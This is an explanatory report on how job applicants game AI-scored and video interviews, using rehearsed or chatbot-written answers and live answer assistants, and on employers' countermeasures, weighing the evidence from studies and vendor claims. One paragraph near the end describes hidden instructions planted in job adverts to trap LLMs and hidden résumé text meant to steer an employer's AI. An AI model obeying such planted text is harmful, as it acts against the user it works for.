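The questions in a recorded interview are often predictable, and nobody is there to ask a follow-up. On a video call, applicants can read from a screen that the interviewer can't see. Applicants can therefore fake an interview even though they have to answer in their own voice, which should make it harder to fake than a cover letter. Some act the way they think the software wants, some recite rehearsed or AI-written answers, and some read out what a live answer assistant shows them. There is good evidence that people do these things, but much less that this raises their scores.

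### Performing for the machine

Many applicants try to guess what interview software rewards. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), which draws on interviews with applicants and comments from Reddit, found 41 Reddit users and nine interviewees who described deliberately using certain keywords in their answers. These people chose to talk about their experiences, so the counts don't show how common the tactic is.

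*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. The researchers typically told one group that an AI would assess them and another that a person would. People who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, a shift the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

The table shows average self-descriptions from four of the studies, on a scale where 7 is the most analytical. (The scale in the third row ran the other way, so its figures are reversed here.)

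| Setting | Participants | Expecting an AI | Expecting a person | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for a job on Upwork | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 5.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| Self-description in two sessions (first session) | 1,138 | 5.85 | 5.60 | 0.26 |

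The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. At a *d* of 0.26, a randomly chosen person who expects an AI would describe themselves more analytically than one who doesn't about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The Upwork result is the closest to real hiring but the least certain, because the researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which job.

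In four other studies, participants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. They believed that their ranking could get them into a pool of research participants. The ranks of the analytical traits add up to between 10 (all four at the top) and 26 (all four at the bottom). The median total was one or two points lower when people expected an AI to assess them, which is equivalent to moving one analytical trait up by one or two places. The effect was smaller, but still present, when an AI did the first assessment and a person made the final decision.

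People also adjust their answers for human assessors. In the two-session study, a third group described themselves with no assessor and averaged 5.42. People expecting a human assessor scored about 0.2 points above that average, and people expecting an AI scored about 0.4 points above it.

#### Would AI assessment change who gets hired?

In Goergen and colleagues' two-session study, participants described themselves twice, at least four days apart. Some expected an AI to assess them one time and a person the other. The researchers then estimated who would be hired by an employer that accepts only people who score above 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking. They found that 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a person did.

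The scores in this study came from participants' descriptions of themselves, and no employer or AI selected anyone. The researchers chose the cut-off, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns. A cut-off of 6 is close to the average, so a small change in people's answers moves many of them across it.

People also rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice, so some would pass once and fail the other time even with the same type of assessor. If scores follow a bell curve, the study's averages and effect sizes suggest that roughly 31% of people would pass only with an AI assessor, close to the reported 27%, and roughly 12% only with a human one. If the type of assessor made no difference, about 20% would still be in each group by chance. Most of the 27% could therefore be ordinary variation, and AI assessment might add about ten percentage points.

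#### Are applicants right about what AI wants?

The effect seems to come from a belief that AI gives more weight to analytical traits. On a 7-point scale, people rated an AI's emphasis on these traits at 5.79 and a human assessor's at 4.19. The belief is easy to change. Participants who were asked to write down why an algorithm might be able to judge emotion and intuition ranked their analytical traits lower than people who expected a human assessor did.

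Goergen and colleagues don't report whether sounding analytical raises an AI's score, so applicants may gain nothing by changing their answers. Some may even adjust their behaviour when no AI is assessing them. The researchers also surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had taken a game-based hiring test from the software company Equalture. Those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was judging them said they had adjusted their behaviour more, though the link was weak (a correlation of 0.12). According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, Equalture's software doesn't use AI.

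#### Do people make things up for an AI?

Inventing experience is more serious than emphasising one real trait over another. Two groups of researchers have tested whether AI scoring leads applicants to invent experience, and their results conflict.

*From Opacity to Transparency*, by Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 466 people recorded interviews for a management job. Some expected a human evaluator, some expected an AI, and some expected an AI and were told what it would assess. Afterwards they rated how much they had made up stories, invented accomplishments or borrowed other people's experiences. On a 7-point scale, those who expected an AI but got no explanation reported about 0.45 points more of this than those who expected a human, and about 0.45 points less honest self-promotion. With the explanation, both differences disappeared. Tripling the bonus for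 a good performance from $4 to $12 made no detectable difference.

The researchers then repeated the test with 398 people applying for a real two-hour job that paid $50. Applicants facing the unexplained AI again admitted to making up more, scoring 0.42 points higher. The average across all groups was only 1.51, where 1 is the lowest possible answer, so most people admitted to making up almost nothing.

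Suen and Hung (2025), in *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews*, studied 144 pairs of applicants and interviewers in recorded and live interviews, each with and without AI scoring. Applicants invented less when an AI helped with the scoring. They were also less deceptive in recorded interviews than in live ones, on every type of deception measured.

The difference may come from what applicants knew about the AI. In an earlier study of real applicants, *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024), Suen and Hung found that the design of the AI interviewer could increase or decrease both honest and deceptive self-presentation. Chance could also have played a part, since splitting 144 pairs four ways leaves about 36 in each group. Suen also co-wrote *From Opacity to Transparency*, so the conflict isn't simply between rival research groups.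 For now, there's no good basis for saying AI scoring in general makes applicants lie more.

#### Does it raise the score?

In Lakhiwal's first experiment, the AI gave an average score of 61.4 out of 100 to people facing the unexplained AI and 56.8 to those who expected a human. According to Lakhiwal and colleagues' appendix, this score, called "affinity", comes from facial movements such as raised eyebrows and is meant to measure traits such as politeness and trustworthiness. The software never assessed what the stories were about or whether they were true, so the higher average may not mean that it rewarded lying. People who felt more stressed or tried harder may have moved their faces differently. The difference in scores was also only just statistically significant.

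Human evaluators in the $50 job experiment gave the opposite result, rating applicants who had faced the unexplained AI 0.41 standard deviations below those who had expected a person. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* summarises this as people penalising exaggeration that the AI missed. But each evaluator had read a writing sample by the applicant and gone through a checklist of signs that a story was credible, which a recruiter with fifty recordings to watch probably wouldn't do. In Suen and Hung's study, interviewers had trouble spotting deception, except for extensive faking in recorded interviews.

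Lakhiwal and colleagues also found that evaluators who saw the AI's score relied on it and discounted their own judgement. An employer that adds a human reviewer may therefore not benefit from that person's scepticism if the reviewer can already see the score.

*Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* (2017) found no significant link in real interviews between how much applicants said they had faked and whether they succeeded. Two earlier field studies had mostly similar results. The average could still hide a benefit if faking helps some applicants and hurts others, or if weak applicants fake more because they need to.

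#### When a bookshelf could change the score

Early video-scoring software also reacted to things unrelated to the applicant's answers. In 2021, reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested one company's personality software with an actress who repeated the same answers. Her scores changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf to the background of a video also changed the scores. HireVue, a large interview-software company, announced the same year that it had stopped analysing faces, but it continued to score what applicants said.

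HireVue dropped facial scoring, which removed one crude way to influence its scores. Other companies kept it, including the one whose software Lakhiwal and colleagues used. Scoring the transcript makes more sense because an applicant's words have something to do with the job, but a chatbot can supply those words.

### Rehearsed and AI-written answers

Applicants have always rehearsed for interviews, and most employers expect them to. *Do Cheaters Prosper?*, a HireVue paper by Papa and Cornell, describes a series of steps with no obvious line between them. An applicant might practise with a coach, look up advice online, take notes from it, keep the page open during the interview, or search for answers while being timed. Like honest tailoring, practice can make a score more accurate if it helps a nervous applicant explain their last job clearly.

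Recorded interviews make it easier for applicants to do more than practice. *Opportunities and challenges of asynchronous video interviews* reports on interviews with human resources staff in Türkiye, who complained of rehearsed performances, leaked questions and answers written with AI. One said that applicants who communicated very well on video didn't show the same energy in person. They may have used a script, but some people are also more relaxed at home.

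#### Can a chatbot's answers earn a better score?

The most direct test is a 2024 experiment by Canagasuriam and Lukacik, who randomly assigned people to complete a recorded interview without ChatGPT, to read its answers word for word, or to give it their résumé and adapt what it wrote. All three groups scored about the same on delivery. The ChatGPT groups seemed less honest to raters, but both still received considerably higher scores for overall performance and for the content of their answers.

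HireVue drew a more reassuring conclusion from tests of its own assessments, though it sells them and so benefits if they look hard to cheat. In those tests, Papa and Cornell gave ChatGPT interview questions and scored its answers with HireVue's AI, on a scale from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). With no further instructions, ChatGPT scored about 3, the same as the average HireVue candidate. With more careful prompting, its scores ranged from 2 to 5, but most were still around 3.

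It did much worse on HireVue's Virtual Job Tryout, a longer assessment with simulated tasks and questions about working style. Its overall score was 1 with minimal prompting and 2 with more. It contradicted itself on the working-style questions and took over an hour on tests designed to take 20 minutes.

Papa and Cornell conclude that a "top-tier candidate prevails". That may be true, but most applicants aren't top-tier. Someone who would score 2 without help gains a point by reading out an average chatbot answer. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 3, that point gets them through, and an honest applicant near the cut-off may lose a place to them.

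This also helps to explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Canagasuriam and Lukacik compared ChatGPT's answers with those of participants in an experiment, who had little reason to prepare. HireVue's comparison was with real applicants, who had probably prepared, so the same answer can look less impressive in that comparison.

The tests are also old by AI standards. Papa and Cornell used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. HireVue (2024) had already published the same tests that June, when better models were available. Its finding that ChatGPT couldn't draw on a candidate's own history depended partly on the prompt, because applicants can include that history in it. There is little reason to expect a late-2026 model to still score around average.

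#### Have scores gone up since ChatGPT?

Papa and Cornell report that scores on HireVue's AI-scored interviews show no upward trend. They infer that most candidates don't use ChatGPT to cheat, since widespread successful use should have raised the average. They give no figures, and the inference conflicts somewhat with their other result, that ChatGPT's answers earn an average score. If so, average candidates could use it heavily without changing the average at all. Weak candidates would gain from relying on it, but strong ones would lose.

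Better evidence comes from Dabdoub and Pool's *Testing After ChatGPT*, which used large samples of real applicants to compare scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Average scores barely changed, and the changes had no consistent direction, so large-scale, successful cheating on those tests was unlikely during the period studied. But the result doesn't rule out a small group of cheats who gained a lot, and multiple-choice tests are different from interviews, where an applicant can recite an AI-written paragraph.

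#### How many applicants share scripts?

HireVue also looked for applicants who had used the same script. In early 2024 it compared 1,000 transcribed answers to the same questions, searching for long sequences of words that two answers shared. The words didn't need to be next to each other, so changing a company name or job title wouldn't hide a match. HireVue flagged fewer than 1% of the answers.

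| Where | Sample | Share with signs of a shared script |
|---|---|---|
| AI-scored interviews | 1,000 answers | Under 1% |
| Recorded interviews, UK | 2,100 candidates | Under 1% |
| Recorded interviews, China | 3,000 candidates | Under 2% |
| Recorded interviews, Japan | 4,500 candidates | None |

This shows that few candidates copied each other. Papa and Cornell say it shows that the vast majority are honest, but the check would miss most AI-written scripts because an LLM can write a new answer for every applicant. The candidates it flagged in the early 2024 study performed poorly and didn't advance, so using a copied script seems to have helped them little.

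Sounding scripted can also count against an applicant. Kamerlin and Ratcliff (2025) argue in *Using AI to prepare for academic interviews* that relying too much on AI preparation may harm a candidate's chances. This is an opinion based on their experience of academic hiring committees, and they can only have noticed the candidates whose preparation was obvious.

### Live answer assistants

Applicants can use a live answer assistant for questions their script doesn't cover. It transcribes each question as the interviewer speaks and sends it to an LLM, which writes an answer for the applicant to read. Some products also read coding problems from the screen and return a solution within a few seconds. Some hide their window during screen sharing, and others run on a separate phone.

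Early users were often easy to catch. Fortune (2024) reported that Greg Yang, a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, interviewed a candidate who tried to use Anthropic's Claude and found it "way too obvious". Typing the question was one of the things that gave applicants away, and purpose-built assistants remove that step. The applicant still has to wait for the answer and read it aloud convincingly.

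#### Do they help people pass?

In the best-known experiment, interviewing.io, a website that helps people practise for technical interviews, told participants in mock coding interviews to rely on ChatGPT. The interviewers didn't know. *Study shows pitfalls of using AI to cheat in job interview exams* reports that ChatGPT answered well enough to fool them. *We ran an experiment to see how easy it is to cheat*, a summary by a software writer, gives the results for 37 interviews. Participants passed 73% of the interviews that used standard questions from a public practice site and 67% of those that used slightly modified versions, but they struggled with questions written from scratch.

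This shows that people can pass a coding interview with a chatbot's help, at least on familiar questions. It doesn't show how much the chatbot helped, because some participants could have solved a standard problem unaided. The sample was too small for the gap between 73% and 67% to be meaningful. The weakness on new questions was found in an early version of ChatGPT, so employers can't assume that current chatbots share it.

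However, few coding interviews assess only the final answer. An interviewer may ask why the applicant chose one approach or what would happen if the data were ten times larger. An AI assistant can answer those questions too, but the applicant then has to keep up a technical conversation they may not understand. No good experiment has measured how well applicants do this with current assistants in ordinary interviews.

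#### Did 38.5% of applicants cheat?

*State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) analyses 19,368 interviews held from July 2025 to January 2026 on the platform of Fabric, a company that sells AI-run interviews with built-in cheating detection. It reports that 38.5% of candidates cheated.

Fabric counted applicants flagged by its own software, which combines more than 20 signals, including eye movements, response times, typing patterns and language, into a probability that the applicant cheated. The company counted everyone with a probability above 40%, so its total can include applicants who, by the software's own estimate, probably didn't cheat.

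If the probabilities are accurate, applicants cheated in about 15% to 63% of all interviews. The low figure counts only the flagged interviews and gives each the minimum probability of 40% (40% of 38.5%). The high figure assumes that every flagged applicant cheated, and adds 40% of the unflagged interviews. The report doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate, because it describes no check of the flags against confessions, recordings of the applicants' screens or any other evidence.

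Fabric does say that its detector catches 85% of cheating. But a detector that flagged everyone would catch 100%, so that figure means little without the share of honest applicants it also flags. Call that share *f*, and the true share of cheats *p*. The share of interviews flagged is then

0.85*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = 0.385

which gives

*p* = (0.385 − *f*) / (0.85 − *f*)

| Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Implied share who really cheated |
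|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 38.5% | 0% |

So Fabric's headline figure is about right if the detector wrongly flags one in ten honest applicants, but much too high if it wrongly flags three in ten. The company doesn't give the actual rate, which also matters to the honest applicants who are flagged.

The flags don't seem to be random. Among people who interviewed more than once, the software flagged 30% every time, 47% never and 23% sometimes. If it had flagged 38.5% of interviews at random, only about 15% of people with two interviews would have two flags, and 47% would have exactly one. Something about the person clearly affects the result. Some people may always cheat, as Vijayvergiya assumes, but it's equally possible that some always look to one side when they think, or pause for just as long each time before they speak.

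The differences between jobs have the same problem. Fabric flagged 48% of candidates for technical roles and 12% for sales roles, which fits the idea that assistants are most useful for questions with a definite answer. But a programmer working through a problem may also look at the screen and pause differently from a salesperson telling a story. Flags tripled between July and September 2025, which Vijayvergiya attributes to social media and better tools, but a change in Fabric's customers or its detector could also have caused the increase. The report gives salaries in Indian rupees, so its figures may not apply well to applicants in other countries.

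Fabric also reports that 61% of flagged candidates scored at least 7, its pass mark, and concludes that "cheating works". It says flagged candidates scored higher than the others, but it doesn't give the pass rate for those it didn't flag. Even a large gap could result from how Fabric flags candidates. Its detector analyses language and typing, and the company advises employers to treat a perfect solution with no hesitation as suspicious. If fluent, polished answers make a flag more likely, flagged candidates will tend to have high scores whether or not they cheated.

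The estimate has spread anyway. In August 2026, Glider AI, which also sells hiring software, cited Fabric's analysis as evidence that AI-assisted cheating has become common (Abinayasree C, in *AI Assisted Cheating in Interviews*). The article repeats Fabric's estimate and adds no new evidence.

#### What applicants admit to

Surveys that ask applicants directly give lower figures. HRTech Edge's *Recruiters Fear GenAI Cheating, But Candidates Say Otherwise* reports one by Talogy, a company that sells talent assessments. In that survey, 15% of 564 people early in their careers and 22% of 138 job seekers said they would rely on generative AI during an assessment. Two-thirds of the 560 hiring managers surveyed worried that candidates were doing so.

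These figures aren't directly comparable with Fabric's, because Talogy asked about assessments in general, including tests that people take alone at home, and about what people would do rather than what they had done. Some respondents presumably didn't want to admit to cheating, while some who said yes may have meant that they would use AI only where the employer allows it. The 22% also comes from only 138 job seekers, so it could be off by about seven points in either direction.

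The surveys and Fabric's flags could both be roughly right if the detector wrongly flags 20–30% of honest applicants, or if many people who cheat won't admit it. The Talogy survey makes it plausible that a substantial minority of applicants would use AI help if they could, and Fabric's report suggests that the share is higher in junior technical jobs. Neither supports the claim that four in ten applicants cheat in interviews. Employers worried enough to bring back in-person interviews are relying mostly on their own experience and on numbers from companies that sell detection tools.

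## How have employers and vendors changed hiring in response?

Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) reports a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment, including unauthorised AI use. One suspicious case among thousands of applicants is enough to put an employer in that group, so the figure reflects employers' worry more than the amount of cheating. Worried employers have changed how they hire, but researchers have tested only a few of these changes. The best experiments concern AI interviewers, which employers also use to save time.

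### Meeting applicants in person

Google requires at least one in-person round, and McKinsey asks hiring managers to arrange at least one in-person meeting (Shibu, *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews*, 2025). Axios also names Cisco among the companies using in-person interviews (*Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots*, 2025). McKinsey first wanted these meetings to see how candidates build rapport, which matters in client work, and Red Hot Cyber reports that AI fraud later strengthened the case for them.

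An in-person interview is probably the most dependable defence against AI tools that supply answers live, because the interviewer can see the whole room. But it usually comes late, since few employers can meet everyone who applies. If two of five finalists got there by reading out AI answers on a video call, meeting them in person exposes both, and the employer chooses from the other three. The two honest applicants displaced by the cheating stay rejected unless the employer goes back to them.

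In-person interviews add travel costs and delays for employers. Watrous notes in a Gartner abstract that organisations hiring remote staff keep interviews virtual to handle high volumes and limit travel costs, and that they sometimes lose qualified candidates to scheduling delays. An applicant who lives far away may have to take a day off work for a one-hour interview. A carer may have to pay for cover, and a disabled applicant may need accessible transport or have to disclose a condition that made no difference on video. It is plausible that in-person rounds improve selection, but there seems to be no study comparing the people an employer hires with and without them.

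Other employers have added another human interview, which slows hiring down. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the employers in a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries had done this.

### Checking identity

*Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026) reports that Cisco and Greenhouse have both partnered with Clear, an identity verification company. Identity verification is meant to catch impersonators. Red Hot Cyber cites an FBI warning about thousands of North Koreans posing as Americans to get remote jobs, and a Gartner survey in which 6% of candidates admitted to some kind of interview fraud. Gartner also predicts that a quarter of candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028.

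A good identity check makes it much harder for someone else to sit the interview, but it doesn't stop a genuine applicant from reading answers off a screen. The check is harder for people whose documents are out of date or in a former name, and it requires all applicants to give personal data to another company before they know whether they have a chance. The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn’t need to be the CIA* (2026), a column on fraud in recruitment, describes personnel staff having to think like a security service.

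### Watching for outside help

Vendors such as Sherlock AI and Interview Guard sell software that they say detects when an applicant opens another tab or app. Many of these products also track eye movements, and some look for deepfakes or a location that doesn't match the application. Coding-test platforms, including HackerRank and CodeSignal, compare submitted code with known solutions, and some record when an applicant pastes code from another window.

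Interviewers also watch for cheating themselves. Rumage repeats the usual advice to watch for shifting eyes, stilted language and fillers such as "Hmm", and mentions a recruiter who reportedly asked an interviewee to close their eyes. A deaf applicant who relies on lip-reading or captions couldn't follow the interview that way, and reading captions also makes the eyes shift. Suspicion can harm honest applicants even when no software is involved. Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had taken for AI. None of the vendor claims Rumage describes comes with evidence that monitored interviews lead to better hires.

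Some recruiters prefer to change the questions. Dominick Prevete, who runs a recruitment firm, asks machine-learning engineers to describe a model they deployed, from the business problem to the first thing that went wrong. He expects real engineers to recall problems and AI-written answers to describe a project that went smoothly. The question takes little effort to ask and probably catches careless AI users, but an LLM can invent a mishap if asked. Role play may be harder to fake. Marshall Scabet, who recruits salespeople, suspected a candidate whose answers were too polished, so he had her handle a customer's objections, and she did badly. He concluded that she had used AI, though an honest candidate with weak sales skills would also have failed. Either way, the employer learned that she handled objections poorly.

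### Banning AI or allowing it

Employers' written rules differ even among companies that hire the same kind of engineer. Rumage describes most of the policies below, and Hume describes Anthropic's in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*.

| Employer | Rule for applicants |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google | No AI in interviews; anyone found using it is disqualified |
| Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant | No AI |
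| Anthropic | No AI in take-home tests unless the instructions allow it |
| Meta | Experimenting with a coding interview that includes an AI assistant |
| Pandium, a small software company | AI allowed in a two-hour coding test, held in person with the team |

Employers can easily ban applicants from using AI, but enforcing the ban is hard. Henry Kirk, who co-founded an engineering agency, told CNBC that more than half of the 700 people who applied for one job used AI on an online coding test, despite explicit instructions not to. When so many applicants ignore a ban, it mostly disadvantages those who obey it. It still makes clear what counts as cheating, which many applicants otherwise have to guess.

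Allowing AI removes that handicap and makes the test more like the job, provided the job involves AI. The employer then has to find out what the applicant adds. At Pandium, nearly every recent applicant has used AI in the coding test, but they must also explain their reasoning to the team and debug the code. Its founder, Cristina Flaschen, says she would almost certainly turn down someone who had to prompt an AI to answer the team's questions. Allowing AI puts applicants who can't afford good tools or have had little practice with them at a disadvantage, unless the employer supplies the tool. Neither employers that ban AI nor those that allow it offer data on who performs better after being hired.

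#### Anthropic's disappearing test

Tristan Hume, who leads a team at Anthropic that makes code run faster on AI chips, designed a take-home test that gave engineering applicants four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and let them use AI. About 1,000 people took it over a year and a half. Several of the company's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees with few other credentials, so a test like this can help newcomers who lose out when employers rely on reputation instead.

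By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude, the company's own model. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every applicant within the time limit. Hume started the second version of the test at the point where that model began to struggle, and set a two-hour limit. That version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in two hours. The person who set that score had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

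Colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume rejected this partly because a ban would be hard to enforce, and partly because he thought engineers, who work with AI every day, should be able to show what they add to it. He also decided against requiring applicants to beat Claude by a wide margin. People spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, while Claude starts at once, so applicants might have done best by letting Claude work while they watched.

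He next tried a harder problem taken from real work, but Opus 4.5 solved it when he gave it longer to think. Engineers on many platforms had struggled with the same problem, so the model probably had plenty of relevant training data. He finally settled on puzzles in a tiny, deliberately awkward programming language, unlike anything engineers normally use. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he gave it, and his colleagues could still beat it on the set.

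Hume says scores on the new test match the quality of applicants' past work, but gives no figures. Past work is also a weaker check on the test than job performance, because an employer can already see much of it. The new test resembles the job less than the original did, which Hume regrets. He designed it to be hard for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Most employers couldn't redesign their tests every few months, and few can try a new model on their test before applicants have access to the model.

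Applicants also spend time on the test, up to 4,000 hours in total if a thousand people work for up to four hours each, for a few dozen jobs. The shorter limit helps anyone who has to fit the test around children or another job.

### Limiting applications and planting traps

Another response is to limit how many applications each person can send. If people can send only ten a month, they have to choose, so an application is once again evidence of interest in that employer. But Freelancer.com already has a monthly limit, and most of the growth in applications there after ChatGPT's release came from more people applying, which a cap on each person can't prevent. Caps are also hardest on people who need many attempts, such as somebody who has been out of work for a year.

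An employer can instead stop accepting applications once it has enough. This favours whoever applies first, which may well be software, over a carer who can't look at job adverts until the children are asleep. No experiment seems to have tested whether either kind of limit improves hiring.

Some employers put an instruction in the job advert to expose applications written by AI. People skip the instruction or can't see it, but an LLM given the whole advert may follow it and add something odd that the employer can recognise. Applicants use the same technique when they hide text in a résumé to steer the employer's AI.

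The trap could catch quite a few people, since most AI-written letters on Freelancer.com went out with little or no editing. It misses anyone who reads the draft carefully or whose model ignores the instruction. So it mainly detects carelessness, which an employer may reasonably care about but which is a poor measure of whether the applicant can do the job. It can also catch the wrong people. A blind applicant's screen reader may read hidden text aloud like any other requirement, and a conscientious applicant may follow a visible instruction because the employer asked. As with application limits, evidence is lacking that the trap leads to better hires.

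### Letting an AI hold the first interview

If written applications no longer help employers tell applicants apart, an employer could interview everyone, but could afford to do so only if software conducted the interviews. Several large experiments have tested interviews by software on real applicants. Each is somewhat relevant to gaming, though none was designed to measure it.

#### An AI voice on the telephone

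For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. From March to June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI, followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

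| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82% | 82% |

The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, shows that retention rose because more people started the job; those who started were no more likely to stay. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* gives a 6% retention gain among people who had started, but in the paper that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer.

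Most of PSG's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be worse. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 in human interviews, which may have given recruiters more to go on. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that hires' productivity did not decline. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

The paper lists reading from a script and parroting buzzwords as risks for AI interviewers, but the experiment doesn't compare applicants who did this with those who didn't. If the AI had let many more bluffers through, more hires should have failed or left early, and there is no sign of that. But one month is a short time to judge. These jobs also pay about $280 to $435 a month and mostly require decent English, so a script may not have helped much.

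Recruiters seem to have hedged against AI interviews. When AI conducted the interview, they gave the interview score roughly 30–50% less weight in their decisions, depending on the statistical controls, and gave the language test more weight. This shift protects an employer from gaming only if someone supervises the test.

Recruiters took longer to decide about people they hadn't spoken to. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from first interview contact to an offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 with a human. The AI cost an estimated $1.30 to $3.03 per interview, compared with $2.48 for a recruiter in the Philippines, so it wouldn't necessarily save money there. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant wouldn't talk to a machine, and 7% had technical failures. Strong accents, unusual speech rates and background noise are also hard for such systems, which could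 disadvantage people with speech impairments. The AI can call at any hour, which suits carers and shift workers. Among surveyed applicants, 3.3% felt discriminated against by gender after an AI interview, compared with 6.0% after a human one.

#### Choosing the interviewer

Of the applicants who chose between the AI and a human, 78% picked the AI. The AI called anyone who hadn't answered the invitation, so some applicants chose while already on the phone with it. Those who picked the AI scored slightly lower on the later tests. They scored 3.14 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.37 for those who picked a human, and 47.5 out of 100 for reasoning, compared with 49.8.

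An applicant who picks the interviewer they expect to impress is gaming in a very mild sense. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of this by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi. They appear to have used the same experiment, so their results are not independent support for it. They consider what happens under three assumptions:

- If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer loses, because it hires more people of every quality, including poor matches.
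- If the employer uses the choice as evidence and applicants don't know, the employer and able applicants gain at the expense of weaker ones.
- If everybody knows, the employer and able applicants gain a little, and weaker applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

These are simulated outcomes, and the measured gap in test scores is small, so an employer that marked people down for choosing the AI would be using weak evidence. It would also penalise people who chose the AI because they could only talk late at night. The model's best overall result came from combining human and AI screening.

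#### Recorded interviews

Recorded interviews save more of the employer's time, but many applicants won't do them. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment led from Monash University. The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to be invited to a recorded interview, invited to a live video call, or just asked to click a link to confirm their interest. The recorded interview had five questions, with up to two minutes for each answer.

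| Share who completed the step | Clicked a link | Live video call | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| Top quarter by CV score | 89% | 70% | 40% |
| Top tenth by CV score | 92% | 71% | 44% |
| Top tenth by experience | 89% | 78% | 36% |

The recorded interview drove away about half of the applicants who would otherwise have continued, and strong applicants left at about the same rate as everyone else. Of every 100 applicants, 25 are in the top quarter by CV score. About 22 of those 25 stayed when they only had to click a link, and about 10 stayed when they had to record an interview. They made up roughly a quarter of the remaining pool in both cases, so willingness to record an interview did not signal a stronger applicant. The figures in the live-call column are rough because only 94 people were invited to the call.

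Men were 5 percentage points more likely than women to complete the recording, but there was no such gap when people only had to click. Telling applicants that an AI would assess them lowered completion by 3 points, which could be chance. Disclosure had a larger effect in *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. About a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would do the matching.

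In a follow-up survey experiment with 606 people, Avery and colleagues found that participants saw recorded interviews as less fair than live ones and assumed more applicants had been invited to them. The two formats hardly differed in time and effort. Employers could therefore reduce the loss cheaply by saying how many people they invite. Human review may also help with fairness. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an employer when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

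The researchers also had professional recruiters and a commercial AI score the 1,019 completed interviews, and looked the applicants up on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a new job, had left unemployment or held a senior role. The AI also gave women and underrepresented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, which could offset some of the effect of women dropping out.

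This is encouraging for AI scoring, but it doesn't show that the scores are hard to game. Applicants had a minute to practise each question before recording, which was long enough to get an answer from a chatbot, and the AI scored only the transcript. If chatbot answers also worked at the next employer, the score would correctly predict who got a new job but wouldn't measure their ability to do it.

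#### Testing the skills on the résumé

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether an AI interview can undo the effects of gaming. The researchers, two of whom are affiliated with micro1, used that company's platform, where an AI asks applicants about each required skill for 30–40 minutes, with follow-up questions and a short coding task for technical roles.

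In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job completed the interview. Some recruiters saw only each person's résumé and a keyword-based match score, while others also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had seen the report. The manager passed 46% of the people chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications for a junior programming job, found a gain of 20 points but was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

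The report seems to have helped partly by exposing skills that applicants listed but lacked. In the second experiment, 21% of those who completed the AI interview listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no ability. A human expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's verdicts on whether a skill was present. A keyword on a résumé, hidden or visible, helps an applicant much less if they then have to answer questions about it. Live answer assistants threaten this check too. The platform gives each interview an automated proctoring score, but the study's final outcome was a manager's opinion, and it has no data on job performance after hiring.

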